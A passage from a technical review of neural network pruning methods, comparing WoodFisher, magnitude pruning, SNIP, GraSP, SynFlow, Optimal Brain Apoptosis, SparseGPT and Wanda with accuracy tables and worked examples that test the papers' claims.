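| ResNet-50 (77.01% unpruned) | 80% | 76.59 | 76.76 | 0.17 |
| | 90% | 75.15 | 75.21 | 0.06 |
| | 95% | 71.72 | 72.12 | 0.40 |
| | 98% | 64.28 | 65.55 | 1.27 |
| MobileNetV1 (72.00% unpruned) | 75% | 69.90 | 70.09 | 0.19 |
| | 89% | 63.02 | 63.87 | 0.85 |

WoodFisher was usually ahead of magnitude pruning straight after each deletion, but retraining removed most of the gap, and the rest mattered only at extreme sparsity. In Singh and Alistarh's headline comparison at 90 per cent sparsity, WoodFisher leads by 0.17 points in a single run. If that run is one of the two in the average, magnitude pruning must have been slightly ahead in the other.

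The comparison gives WoodFisher and magnitude pruning the same number of epochs, but WoodFisher uses more computation. One WoodFisher pruning step on ResNet-50 took 15 to 47 minutes, depending on the settings. Eight steps at the slower speed come to about six hours, in a run that took roughly two and a half days on four GPUs. With magnitude pruning, those hours could have been used for more training.

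### Surveys of magnitude pruning

Two surveys had already cast doubt on the value of elaborate pruning scores. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) found that well-tuned magnitude pruning could match more complicated methods on large networks. One of these was variational dropout, which learns how much noise each weight can tolerate and removes the weights that tolerate the most. In the survey's ResNet-50 results, as quoted by Singh and Alistarh, magnitude pruning reached 75.33 per cent accuracy at 80 per cent sparsity, against 75.28 for variational dropout. At 90 per cent sparsity, the figures were 73.75 and 73.84. At 95 per cent, magnitude pruning reached 70.59, between two variational dropout results of 69.41 and 71.81. It fell far behind only at about 98 per cent sparsity, with 57.90 against 64.52.

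Part of the tuning was choosing how much to prune each layer. Gale and colleagues got better results by leaving the first layer intact and pruning the last less than the others. When Singh and Alistarh used this pattern for both methods at 89 per cent overall sparsity, magnitude pruning reached 75.07 per cent accuracy and WoodFisher 75.23. At 98 per cent sparsity, their global magnitude pruning beat the survey's 57.90 per cent by more than 6 points, about five times the further gain from WoodFisher. The training recipes also differed, so global ranking may not account for the whole improvement, but how one applies magnitude pruning clearly matters more than replacing it with a curvature score.

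In a 2020 survey, Blalock and colleagues warned that few papers compared their methods on the same networks and data. Even results on the same network and data can mislead, because the unpruned networks may differ in accuracy. In the papers that pruned ResNet-50 to about 80 per cent sparsity, the unpruned networks ranged from 74.9 to 77.5 per cent accuracy, a range about fifteen times as large as WoodFisher's lead over global magnitude pruning. The WoodFisher comparison avoids this problem because both methods start from the same trained network. WoodFisher's advantage there is much smaller than the figures from separate papers would suggest.

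### Sparse solutions in a flat region

*Directional Pruning of Deep Neural Networks* (Chao, Xing and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that doesn't use the inverse Hessian. It builds on the observation that many eigenvalues of a trained network's Hessian are close to zero. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along one direction, called an eigenvector, so the loss hardly changes when the weights move along directions with near-zero eigenvalues. Directional pruning looks for weights that it can shrink to zero by moving only along these flat directions.

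The method makes a list with +1 for every positive weight and −1 for every negative one. Subtracting this list from the weights would shrink them all, but would usually raise the loss. So the method projects the list onto the flat directions, which means finding the closest list that lies entirely within them. The score s_j is entry j of the projection multiplied by the sign of weight j. A positive score means that the weight can shrink, and a negative one means that it has to grow to compensate for the others. The new weight is

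sign(w_j)·max(0, |w_j| − λ·s_j)

where a larger λ, here the strength of the pruning, sets more weights to zero.

Suppose a network outputs 2w_1 + w_2, both weights are 1 and the right answer is 3. Moving the weights along the flat direction (1, −2) leaves the output unchanged. Projecting the weights' signs, (1, 1), onto this direction gives (−0.2, 0.4). Directional pruning subtracts λ times this projection from the weights, so at λ = 2.5 weight 2 shrinks to zero, weight 1 grows to 1.5 and the output is still 3. OBS could reach the same point in one jump, whereas directional pruning moves there continuously as λ increases.

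Finding the flat directions of a large network would take too much computation, so Chao and colleagues train with an algorithm called gRDA. For each weight, it keeps a running total of the gradient steps, starting from the weight's initial value. It sets the weight to this total shrunk towards zero by a threshold that grows slowly during training, so weights whose totals are smaller in magnitude than the threshold become zero. Chao and colleagues prove that this approximates directional pruning as the learning rate approaches zero, under assumptions about how training settles down.

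On ResNet-50, gRDA reached 73 per cent accuracy with 92 per cent of the weights at zero and no retraining. The gradual methods in the table above performed similarly, reaching about 75 per cent at 90 per cent sparsity and 72 at 95. It is harder to establish whether the algorithm stayed in the flat region. For two CIFAR classifiers, Chao and colleagues found a path of low loss between the gRDA solution and the ordinary one, as long as they tuned the threshold's growth. They also found that the difference between the two solutions lay almost entirely outside the ten most sharply curved directions. This second test is weak, because a random direction in a space with millions of dimensions would also have almost no overlap with those ten.

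### Groups of weights in BERT

*The Optimal BERT Surgeon* (Kurtic, Campos and colleagues, 2022) extended WoodFisher to BERT, a language model that users adapt to tasks such as answering questions about a text. WoodFisher kept all its gradients in memory during pruning, which was not feasible for BERT. The new version updates its estimate of the inverse Hessian one gradient at a time, discarding each gradient after use. It uses 1,024 gradients and blocks of 50 weights, and fits on a single graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory.

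Kurtic and colleagues also extended the OBS formula to groups of weights, since some processors run faster when zeros come in groups. If w_Q lists the weights in group Q, and [F⁻¹]_QQ is the part of the inverse that covers them, the cost of deleting the whole group is

½·w_Q·([F⁻¹]_QQ)⁻¹·w_Q

For weights 1 and 2 of the earlier four-weight example, this gives 5.95, the true increase in loss from deleting both, whereas their separate scores add up to only 0.62. The method still ignores interactions between groups. Finding the exact best set of groups would require comparing too many combinations to be practical.

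The main competing method was movement pruning, a first-order method that removes weights that move towards zero while the model adapts to its task. On a question-answering benchmark, Kurtic and colleagues' method scored more than 2 points higher at the same sparsity, measured by word overlap with the correct answers. It could also match movement pruning's accuracy with a third as many weights. These gains are larger than WoodFisher's on ResNet-50, but they are measured against movement pruning rather than magnitude pruning. Kurtic and colleagues cite work in which well-tuned magnitude pruning during BERT's general training competed with movement pruning, though they report beating that magnitude method too.

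### Removing whole channels

Pruning individual weights reduces running time by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of weights. Singh and Alistarh's ResNet-50, with 90 per cent of its weights set to zero, processed one image in 4.3 milliseconds using software designed for sparse networks, compared with 7.1 milliseconds for the full network. Ordinary software runs no faster when the zeros are scattered through the weight matrices. It does run faster when a whole channel, the set of weights that produces one feature map in an image network, is removed, because the remaining matrices are smaller.

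Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues introduced a first-order score for channels in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2017). Ebrahimi and Klabjan (2021), in *Neuron-Based Pruning of Deep Neural Networks with Better Generalization*, apply the same idea to single units. If a unit has activation a, removing it changes a to zero, so the first-order Taylor estimate of the change in loss is

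|a·∂L/∂a|

Backpropagation already calculates this derivative, so the score adds almost no computation. The score also doesn't have to be zero at a minimum, unlike the first-order score for a weight. At a minimum, a weight's gradients average to zero over the training data, but taking the absolute value for each example before averaging prevents this cancellation. If the product is 0.3 for one image and −0.3 for another, the average is zero but the average absolute value is 0.3.

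Ebrahimi and Klabjan combine this score with a preference for flat solutions. They add a penalty to the loss when the Hessian's largest eigenvalue exceeds a limit, then keep the units to which the penalized loss is most sensitive. K-FAC makes this eigenvalue easy to estimate because the largest eigenvalue of a Kronecker product of two covariance matrices is the product of their largest eigenvalues.

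### Optimal Brain Apoptosis

Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Brain Apoptosis*, tried to restore the interactions between layers that block methods discard. The second-order part of their score for weight i is

w_i·Σ_j H_ij·w_j

OBD keeps only the term with j = i. Including the other terms does not require storing the Hessian H, because multiplying it by the vector of all weights gives every sum at once. However, the resulting score also counts interactions with weights that will remain in the network, as though pruning would remove every weight.

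To calculate the products, Sun and colleagues find which pairs of layers interact. Two layers interact if one feeds into the other, or if their outputs enter the same matrix multiplication, as in a transformer's attention layers. An extra forward pass then carries the combined effect of changes in the earlier layers through the network.

They describe the result as free of approximation, which seems too strong. Every term in their published formulas has the gradient of the loss at some layer's output as a factor, so the formulas give zero for a network that fits its data perfectly. For a network that outputs w_1·w_2, with both weights and the target equal to 1, the mixed second derivative of half the squared error is 1, but the formulas give 0. The formulas appear to leave out the Gauss-Newton part of the curvature, which WoodFisher and related methods try to estimate.

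The score may still rank channels well, and Sun and colleagues tested this by ablation. They switched off channels of ResNet-32 one at a time and compared the change in loss with each method's ranking, using a rank correlation that equals 1 for a perfect match. Within layers, the correlation for their score on CIFAR-100 was 0.44, against 0.29 for the Taylor score and 0.27 for magnitude. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.42, against 0.41 for Taylor. When they ranked channels from different layers together, the best method depended on how they rescaled each layer's scores.

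The next table gives ImageNet accuracy after channel pruning and fine-tuning. ViT-B/16 is a transformer for images. EigenDamage is a 2019 method that prunes along the eigenvectors of K-FAC.

| Score | ResNet-50, about 2 times faster | ViT-B/16, about 1.3 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned network | 76.15 | 81.07 |
| Magnitude | 75.12 | 77.03 |
| Taylor | 75.26 | 77.65 |
| OBD for channels | 74.86 | not tested |
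| OBS for channels | 75.48 | not tested |
| EigenDamage | 75.30 | not tested |
| Optimal Brain Apoptosis | 75.62 | 79.64 |

On ResNet-50, the gain is half a point over magnitude and 0.36 points over the Taylor score. The 2-point gain over Taylor on the transformer is more impressive, though it was measured on one network and against only two other scores. Results on the smaller CIFAR datasets were mixed. For a VGG19 network on CIFAR-10, the Taylor score did slightly better under light pruning, and a K-FAC version of OBD did better under heavy pruning.

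When Sun and colleagues scored individual weights, vanishing gradients made some scores zero, so they added each weight's magnitude to its score. With half its weights removed, ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 73.4 per cent using this mixed score and 70.7 per cent using magnitude alone. At 80 per cent sparsity, the figures were 47.1 and 16.1 per cent. Pruning only a tenth of the weights by the Taylor or OBD score reduced the network to chance accuracy, which suggests that these scores did not include the magnitude term and makes them useless as a comparison. Five years earlier, one-shot pruning with WoodFisher had left a ResNet-50 of the same initial accuracy at about 73.7 per cent with half its weights removed. WoodFisher also adjusted the surviving weights and left the first layer unpruned, so the comparison is not controlled, but it gives no sign that the newer score is better for this task.

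Scoring one batch of data took about 6 times as long as an ordinary training step on ResNet-32 and 16 times as long on ViT-B/16, where the attention layers accounted for nearly half the time. A full pruning stage on ResNet-32, with 50 rounds of scoring, took about 4.2 hours.

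## Pruning before training with SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow

Deleting weights from a trained network reduces the compute needed to run it, but the full network still has to be trained first. If engineers could choose which weights to delete before training, hardware or software that exploits zeros could reduce the compute needed for training too. Suitable small networks seem to exist, since work on the lottery ticket hypothesis found subnetworks that reach full accuracy when trained alone from an early point. However, the researchers had to train the full network to find them.

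Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon ignore the gradient because they assume that training has reached a minimum, where it is close to zero. An untrained network has random weights and is nowhere near a minimum, so ignoring the gradient is not justified. *FedFit* (2026) raises the same objection to pruning during federated training, in which many devices train a shared network that is still learning. The first-order score |g_i·w_i| fails at a minimum but gives usable values at the start of training.

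### SNIP

*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) uses this first-order score to prune a network once, before any training. It derives the score by giving each weight a switch c_i, which is 1 if the connection is present and 0 if it is absent, so the network uses c_i·w_i in place of w_i. It then treats c_i as a continuous number and calculates how the loss changes as c_i moves slightly below 1, rather than turning off each switch in turn. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to c_i is g_i·w_i, and one backward pass gives it for every weight. SNIP ranks all the weights in a single list by the absolute value of this derivative, keeps the highest and trains the remaining network in the usual way.

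Because its score uses an absolute value, SNIP keeps some weights whose deletion would lower the loss. Lee and colleagues reason that a weight that strongly affects the loss in either direction should stay, so that training can adjust it.

Lee and colleagues calculate the scores from a single batch of about 100 training examples. The scores also depend on the random starting weights. If these are too large, units with a saturating nonlinearity such as the sigmoid produce nearly constant outputs, and the gradients carry little information about the connections. They therefore recommend scaling the starting weights to keep the variance of the signal the same from layer to layer. *A Signal Propagation Perspective for Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2019) also found that the choice of starting weights critically affected the scores and the pruned network.

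Lee and colleagues reported that SNIP produced extremely sparse networks with virtually the same accuracy as the unpruned ones. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, repeated five of the CIFAR-10 experiments, at 95 or 97 per cent sparsity. Their pruned networks were about as accurate as those in the SNIP paper, but their unpruned networks were more accurate, apparently because the unpruned networks in the SNIP paper had been poorly tuned. In the SNIP paper, pruning VGG-16 to 97 per cent sparsity raised its accuracy from 91.7 to 92.0 per cent, whereas in the replication it lowered accuracy from 93.6 to 92.1 per cent. Across the five networks, pruning lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points in the replication, compared with at most 0.5 in the original.

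### GraSP

Wang, Zhang and Grosse (2020) argue in *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow* that pruning before training should preserve the network's ability to learn rather than its loss, because the untrained network performs no better than chance. Removing a connection may leave the loss unchanged but block the signals that other weights need for training. When they used SNIP to remove 99 per cent of the weights, it tended to delete almost an entire layer.

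Their method, Gradient Signal Preservation or GraSP, looks at the squared length of the gradient, g·g. A small step of gradient descent with learning rate η lowers the loss by about η·(g·g), so a longer gradient means faster initial progress. If the weights change by d, the gradient changes from g to about g + H·d, and its squared length changes by about

2·d·H·g

Deleting weight i sets d to −w_i for that weight and zero for the rest. Leaving out the factor of 2, the GraSP score is

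−w_i·(H·g)_i

A positive score predicts that deleting the weight will increase the gradient's norm, and a negative score predicts a decrease. GraSP deletes the weights with the highest scores. Backpropagation can calculate H·g without storing H. The product's entry for weight i is Σ_j H_ij·g_j, so it includes interactions between weights. If H were the identity matrix, the score would be SNIP's without the absolute value.

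Wang and colleagues also connect the score to later training through the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a gradient step changes the network's predictions on all the training examples. Errors along the kernel's eigenvectors with large eigenvalues shrink fastest. The squared length of the gradient is the sum of the squared errors along all the eigenvectors, each multiplied by its eigenvalue, so a long gradient suggests that much of the error is along eigenvectors where it will shrink quickly. The argument relies on the kernel staying nearly constant during training, which is approximately true only of very wide networks.

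A gradient can also be long because the network performs badly. The one-weight network from the first section has output w·x and w = 1. Its gradient is −2 and its Hessian is 4, so the GraSP score is −1·(4·(−2)) = 8, which is positive and so favours deletion. Deleting the weight triples the length of the gradient, from 2 to 6, but it also raises the loss from 0.5 to 4.5. Wang and colleagues recognize that pruning may lengthen the gradient by raising the loss. To reduce this effect, they smooth the network's predictions with a temperature, a constant that divides its raw outputs.

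Wang and colleagues report that removing 80 per cent of a VGG-16 network's weights with GraSP lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. They also compared GraSP with SNIP on ResNet-50, and Frankle and colleagues repeated the comparison. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

| Sparsity | GraSP, Wang and colleagues | SNIP, Wang and colleagues | GraSP, Frankle and colleagues | SNIP, Frankle and colleagues |
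|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 75.7 | 75.7 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 60% | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.4 | 73.9 |
| 80% | 72.0 | 69.7 | 71.0 | 71.2 |
| 90% | 68.1 | 62.0 | 67.0 | 65.7 |

In the replication, GraSP's lead over SNIP at 90 per cent sparsity falls from 6.1 points to 1.3, and SNIP is slightly ahead at lower sparsity. The two groups used different training settings and may have calculated SNIP's scores from different examples. At 90 per cent sparsity, both methods are well below the 75.15 per cent accuracy that Singh and Alistarh reached with gradual magnitude pruning, though Singh and Alistarh started from a better unpruned network.

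### SynFlow and the conservation of saliency

In *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) explain mathematically why SNIP tends to empty a layer. They define layer-collapse as the removal of every weight in one layer while other layers still have weights that could be pruned. If no path bypasses that layer, signals can no longer pass from input to output, and training cannot repair the damage.

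A pruning score can take the form w·∂R/∂w, where w is a weight and R is a function of the network's outputs. If R is the loss, this is SNIP's score before taking the absolute value. *A Second-Order Perspective on Pruning at Initialization and Knowledge Transfer* (2025) treats a weight multiplied by a derivative as the general form of scores for pruning before training.

A hidden unit has total input z and output f(z). An incoming weight w_k multiplies a signal x_k, so its score is w_k·x_k·∂R/∂z. The products w_k·x_k add up to z, so the incoming scores add up to z·∂R/∂z. The outgoing weights all multiply f(z), so their scores add up to f(z)·∂R/∂f. If f is the ReLU function, which outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise, then f(z) = f′(z)·z. The chain rule gives ∂R/∂z = f′(z)·∂R/∂f, so the two sums are equal.

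Summing the scores over a layer's units shows that the total is the same on both sides of the layer. In a fully connected network without biases, every layer of weights therefore has the same total score. If one layer has a million weights and another has ten thousand, the average score in the larger layer is a hundred times lower. Ranking all the weights together and deleting the lowest therefore removes weights mostly from the largest layer, and heavy pruning in one step can remove every weight in it.

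The equality does not hold exactly for SNIP, which takes absolute values, for GraSP, which uses the Hessian, or for networks with batch normalization. Tanaka and colleagues applied SNIP and GraSP to an untrained VGG19 network and found that a layer's average score was still roughly inversely proportional to its size.

A network with five weights can show both the problem and the solution. Three inputs feed one hidden unit, which feeds two outputs. All the weights and inputs are 1, and R is the sum of the outputs, which is 6. Each of the three first-layer weights has a score of 2 and each of the two second-layer weights has a score of 3, so each layer's total is 6. Deleting the three lowest-scoring weights at once removes the whole first layer. If we instead delete one first-layer weight and recalculate, R falls to 4 and the remaining four weights all have a score of 2, so the second deletion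 can come from either layer. When we recalculate again, the lowest scores are in the layer that still has two weights. The third deletion therefore comes from that layer and leaves one weight in each, the fewest that can connect an input to an output.

Tanaka and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose all the scores are positive, every layer has the same total, and the scores deleted in each step add up to less than that total. Then pruning cannot empty a layer, because the step that removed its last weights would have to delete the layer's entire total. Their algorithm, SynFlow, obtains positive scores by replacing every weight with its absolute value, setting every input to 1 and using the sum of the outputs as R. To score a weight, this method multiplies the absolute weights along each path from input to output that passes through it, then adds up the products. SynFlow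 recalculates the scores 100 times during pruning and uses no training data.

In tests on 12 combinations of networks and datasets, SynFlow consistently beat SNIP, GraSP, magnitude and random pruning when fewer than about 3 per cent of the weights remained. With more weights remaining, it was competitive, but SNIP and GraSP were sometimes better. Recalculating SNIP's scores many times during pruning delayed layer-collapse but did not prevent it.

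### Shuffling, reinitializing and inverting

SynFlow's success without data made it less clear what SNIP and GraSP gained from using data. Frankle and colleagues investigated this with four image classifiers. Two of them, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, classified CIFAR-10 photographs, while ResNet-18 used TinyImageNet and ResNet-50 used the full ImageNet. They pruned each network once before training and then trained it on the full schedule. For comparison, they pruned trained networks once by magnitude and then repeated the full training schedule.

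The table shows the highest sparsity at which each method still matched the accuracy of the unpruned network.

| Network and data | Random, before training | SynFlow | SNIP | Magnitude, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 59% | 59% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 20% | 79% | 89.3% | 96.5% |

Magnitude pruning after training matched full accuracy up to 73.8 per cent sparsity on ResNet-20 and 67.2 per cent on ResNet-50. On these two networks, no method applied before training matched full accuracy beyond the low sparsities that random pruning also tolerates. Ranking the untrained weights by magnitude was surprisingly competitive with the other methods applied before training. It was the best of them on ResNet-20, and on VGG-16 it was at most 0.4 points behind the best at the sparsities where pruning after training loses no accuracy.

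Magnitude pruning after training had an advantage in this comparison because it trained the network twice. *SOSP* (2021), which uses a second-order score to remove larger structures such as whole filters, also gave networks pruned before training two training cycles, and they then did almost as well as networks pruned after training. This suggests that some of the gap in other comparisons comes from the amount of training, although the result is for one score and a different kind of pruning.

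Frankle and colleagues also ran tests that don't depend on that comparison. In the first, they randomly shuffled each mask within its layers, so that every layer kept the same number of weights but in different places. For all the methods, the networks were at least as accurate as before. In the second, they kept the masks and drew new random starting weights, and accuracy again did not fall. Shuffling does lower accuracy when masks are chosen by magnitude after training. On ResNet-20, those masks matched the full network's accuracy up to 73.8 per cent sparsity, but only up to 49 per cent when shuffled.

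Shuffling could have helped by reconnecting weights that a mask had kept but cut off from the output. Frankle and colleagues found that shuffling raised the number of usable weights by at most 0.26 per cent at the sparsities of main interest. For a small fully connected digit classifier, shuffling reduced accuracy only at the highest sparsities, if at all.

Before training, the scores are useful mostly for setting how many weights each layer keeps, since choosing the same number at random within each layer works equally well. Even the magnitudes of random weights can therefore be useful, because common initialization schemes give wider layers smaller weights, so ranking by magnitude removes more weights from wide layers. Quite different shares per layer can also work about equally well. In the early layers of ResNet-20, SynFlow removed less than 30 per cent of the weights and GraSP removed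 more than 60 per cent, but all the methods applied before training finished within 1 point of each other.

The third test inverted each ranking, deleting the weights that the method ranked most important. Accuracy fell for magnitude pruning, SNIP and SynFlow but did not change for GraSP. The GraSP result contradicts the idea that its networks train well because their gradients are longer. In some cases GraSP's accuracy improved when Frankle and colleagues deleted the weights with scores closest to zero, whose removal should change the length of the gradient least.

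Tanaka and colleagues dispute that these tests undermine SynFlow. They designed it to avoid layer-collapse, which depends on how many weights each layer keeps, and they argue that the fall in accuracy after inversion shows that it ranks layers correctly. This is a fair defence at extreme sparsity, where a bad allocation can disconnect the network, but in making it they concede that SynFlow's choices within a layer may be no better than random. Those choices can even be worse than random. On a modified ResNet-18, Frankle and colleagues found that SynFlow did no better than random pruning, and that shuffling its masks greatly improved accuracy. SynFlow had concentrated its deletions on particular units, and shuffling spread them out.

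The same scores become more specific as training proceeds. When Frankle and colleagues applied SNIP after training, shuffling reduced accuracy on ResNet-18 and made less difference on the other networks. They also found that good masks exist early in training, long before weight magnitudes can be used to find them. Masks taken from fully trained networks can achieve high accuracy when applied to the weights from step 1,000 or 2,000, but magnitude pruning during training did not match that accuracy until 25,000 to 36,000 steps, or 40 to 46 per cent of the way through.

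*Prospect Pruning* (2022) tries to get some of this information sooner. It takes several steps of gradient descent and differentiates the resulting loss with respect to the mask, so the gradient includes each connection's effect on those steps. It then resets the weights to their starting values, prunes the network and trains it.

### Magnitude, loss and gradient length under gradient flow

Lubana and Dick (2020), in *A Gradient Flow Framework for Analyzing Network Pruning*, explain how the scores are related. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so the weights change at the rate −g and the gradient changes at the rate −H·g. They start from the squared magnitude of the weights, w·w, and ask how it changes during training. Its first derivative with respect to time is

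−2·w·g

This is the first-order prediction of the change in loss from removing the weights, multiplied by 2. Differentiating again gives

2·g·g + 2·w·H·g

and the second term contains the product used by GraSP. Magnitude pruning thus uses the current size of the weights, SNIP's score measures how fast their squared size is changing, and GraSP's score is part of how that rate changes.

The relationship supports using loss-preserving scores before training, a practice Wang and colleagues had questioned. Weights with a small |w·g| have squared sizes that change slowly. Removing them disturbs the course of training least, so preserving the loss can make sense even when the loss is high.

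Lubana and Dick also argue that keeping large weights should make the loss fall faster. Their argument uses the fall in the loss as an upper bound on the squared distance the weights have moved. The bound as published seems to lack a factor for training time. For example, with the loss 0.05·(w − 1)², moving a weight from 0 to 1 covers a squared distance of 1 but lowers the loss by only 0.05. Their claim that magnitude pruning speeds up learning therefore depends on their experiments.

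In these experiments they removed whole filters in 1, 5 or 25 rounds, training the networks for an epoch before each round. They also tested a combined score, |w|·|w·g|, which favours removing small weights that have little effect on the loss. The table gives percentage accuracy with one round of pruning.

| Network and data | Filters removed | Unpruned | Magnitude | Loss-preserving | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
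| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | 75% | 93.1 | 92.05 | 92.01 | 92.13 |
| MobileNetV1, CIFAR-10 | 75% | 92.3 | 91.71 | 91.17 | 91.73 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 60% | 93.1 | 91.41 | 91.09 | 91.54 |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-100 | 65% | 69.6 | 67.89 | 68.61 | 69.01 |
| MobileNetV1, CIFAR-100 | 65% | 69.1 | 68.01 | 67.16 | 68.52 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 50% | 71.0 | 66.92 | 66.88 | 67.10 |

Across all three schedules, magnitude beat the loss-preserving score in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 1.4 points, and the combined score beat the loss-preserving score in all 18. Some of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The combined score also beat magnitude alone in five of the six comparisons with 25 rounds, so the gradient still added some useful information to magnitude.

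Lubana and Dick found that pruning to lengthen the gradient can produce poor networks even after slight training. The method aggressively prunes the filters whose removal raises the training loss most, which permanently damages the earlier layers. The one-weight network above has the same problem on a small scale, since its gradient triples only because deleting the weight undoes the network's progress. Together with the inversion test, this is good evidence against trying to lengthen the gradient, but it leaves open whether preserving the gradient's length is useful.

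### Curvature at initialization

In *What Scalable Second-Order Information Knows for Pruning at Initialization*, Navarrete, Cuadrado and colleagues (2026) test pruning scores based on two estimates of the curvature of each weight: the diagonal of the empirical Fisher matrix and Hutchinson's estimate of the diagonal of the Hessian. Earlier research suggested that training mostly follows a few directions of high curvature, which appear early and persist. If so, curvature measured before training might help to identify the weights that will matter later.

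Hutchinson's method estimates the diagonal of the Hessian H by multiplying H by a vector v of random signs, then multiplying each entry of the result by the corresponding sign in v. Suppose there are two weights, and H has 2 on the diagonal and 1.8 off it. The method gives 3.8 for both weights when v = (1, 1) and 0.2 for both when v = (1, −1). These average to 2, the correct diagonal entry, because the off-diagonal terms cancel. Each sample needs only one Hessian-vector product, so the work per sample grows in proportion to the number of weights.

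Navarrete and colleagues tested VGG networks, residual networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. They report that the second-order estimates identified critical weights better than first-order baselines, and that the Hutchinson scores consistently matched or beat existing methods for pruning before training. They also improved the scores that use data, and reduced layer-collapse, by first updating the averages that batch normalization uses to rescale signals. In an untrained network these averages do not yet reflect the data, and Tanaka and colleagues had already found that how batch normalization was handled strongly affected SNIP and GraSP. A fair test of curvature therefore has to update the averages first for every method that uses data.

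A curvature score could beat SNIP or GraSP by choosing better how many weights to keep in each layer, even if its choice of weights within each layer were no better than random. Beating them would therefore not answer the main objection from Frankle and colleagues. Shuffling the score's masks within each layer would test whether the choice of individual weights matters, because accuracy should then fall. Showing that early curvature can replace the information gained in training would also require the pruned networks to match networks pruned by magnitude after training, with the same total amount of training.

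The empirical Fisher is harder to justify than Hutchinson's estimate. It does not vanish before training, because the errors are large, but it can still be far from the curvature, as it was for the one-weight network. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026) adds that Fisher pruning commonly ranks weights by the diagonal entry alone, without multiplying it by the squared weight. This protects a near-zero weight if the curvature is high, even though deleting it would hardly change the network.

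Hutchinson's estimate of the Hessian diagonal avoids the bias of the empirical Fisher, but the diagonal leaves out interactions between weights. WoodFisher outperformed magnitude pruning on a trained ResNet-20 because it accounted for these interactions.

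## SparseGPT and Wanda on large language models

Most of the methods so far rely on training the network during or after pruning. That training usually takes too much compute for a language model with tens or hundreds of billions of weights, so researchers prune such models in one shot. They run a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the trained model, delete weights, and use the result without further training.

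*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) adapted Optimal Brain Surgeon to large language models. A few months later, *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed Wanda, a much simpler score that often does almost as well. Both methods are designed to preserve the output of each layer rather than the loss of the whole model.

### The layer-wise problem

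A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W, which has one row for each output and one column for each input. Let X hold the inputs that the calibration text produces, with one column per token (a word or piece of a word). The layer's outputs are then WX. Layer-wise pruning looks for a matrix Ŵ that has enough zeros and keeps the squared error

‖WX − ŴX‖²

as small as possible. L-OBS had taken the same approach to image classifiers.

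Each output depends on only one row of W, so the error is a sum over rows. If d is the change to one row, that row's error is d·XXᵀ·d, which is exactly quadratic in d and has Hessian 2XXᵀ. Papers usually drop the 2, which affects neither the ranking of the weights nor the update. The diagonal entries of XXᵀ measure how large each input is, and the off-diagonal entries measure how pairs of inputs vary together. Every row has the same Hessian because every output receives the same inputs, so the whole layer needs only one copy of XXᵀ.

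Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon assume that pruning starts at a minimum and that higher-order terms can be ignored. Both assumptions hold exactly here, because the layer's error is zero before pruning and is quadratic in the weights. But XXᵀ contains no gradient of the model's loss, so equal errors at two outputs count equally even if one affects the model's predictions much more than the other. In K-FAC's terms, XXᵀ keeps the activation covariance and replaces the gradient covariance with the identity matrix.

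### SparseGPT column by column

Finding the best mask and the best values for the surviving weights together is intractable for large layers. For a given mask, ordinary least squares gives the best values in each row. But different rows lose different weights, so each row needs its own matrix inverse, which means thousands of large inversions per layer.

SparseGPT avoids this by processing the columns in the same order for every row. When it deletes a weight, it adjusts only the weights to the right in that row. At any column, all the rows can therefore use the same inverse. The procedure for one layer is:

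1. Compute XXᵀ from the calibration inputs, add a small multiple of the identity matrix, and invert the result.
2. Take the next 128 columns and score each weight by w²/[H⁻¹]_jj, where H covers only column j and the columns to its right. Mark the lowest-scoring weights for deletion, up to the target sparsity.
3. Go through these columns from left to right. Set each marked weight to zero and apply the Optimal Brain Surgeon update to the weights on its right. Each unmarked weight keeps the value it has when its column is reached.
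4. After each column, remove that column from the inverse with one step of Gaussian elimination, which takes far less computation than a new inversion.
5. Return to step 2, using the updated weights.

Choosing the mask for 128 columns at a time lets some columns lose more weights than others. If the mask were chosen one column at a time, the score would rank weights by magnitude alone, because [H⁻¹]_jj is the same for every row in a column. For 2:4 sparsity, in which two of every four consecutive weights are zero, the blocks are four columns wide. Some Nvidia chips can process matrices with this pattern faster than full ones.

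SparseGPT's running time grows with the cube of the layer's width, compared with the fourth power for exact reconstruction. Frantar and Alistarh used it to prune OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion weights, in under 4.5 hours. However, the method is less able to compensate for deleting weights in the last columns, because there are few weights to their right left to adjust.

### Wanda's score

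Wanda's score follows from SparseGPT's if we ignore the off-diagonal entries of XXᵀ. Let ‖x_j‖² be the sum of the squares of input j over all the calibration tokens, which is the jth diagonal entry. The inverse of a diagonal matrix has the reciprocals on its diagonal, so

w²/[(XXᵀ)⁻¹]_jj = w²·‖x_j‖²

Taking the square root gives Wanda's score, |w|·‖x_j‖. Sun and colleagues point out that this is essentially Optimal Brain Damage applied to the layer's output error. It is a second-order score, but it needs no backward pass. The compensating update to the surviving weights is zero when the Hessian is diagonal, so Wanda leaves them unchanged.

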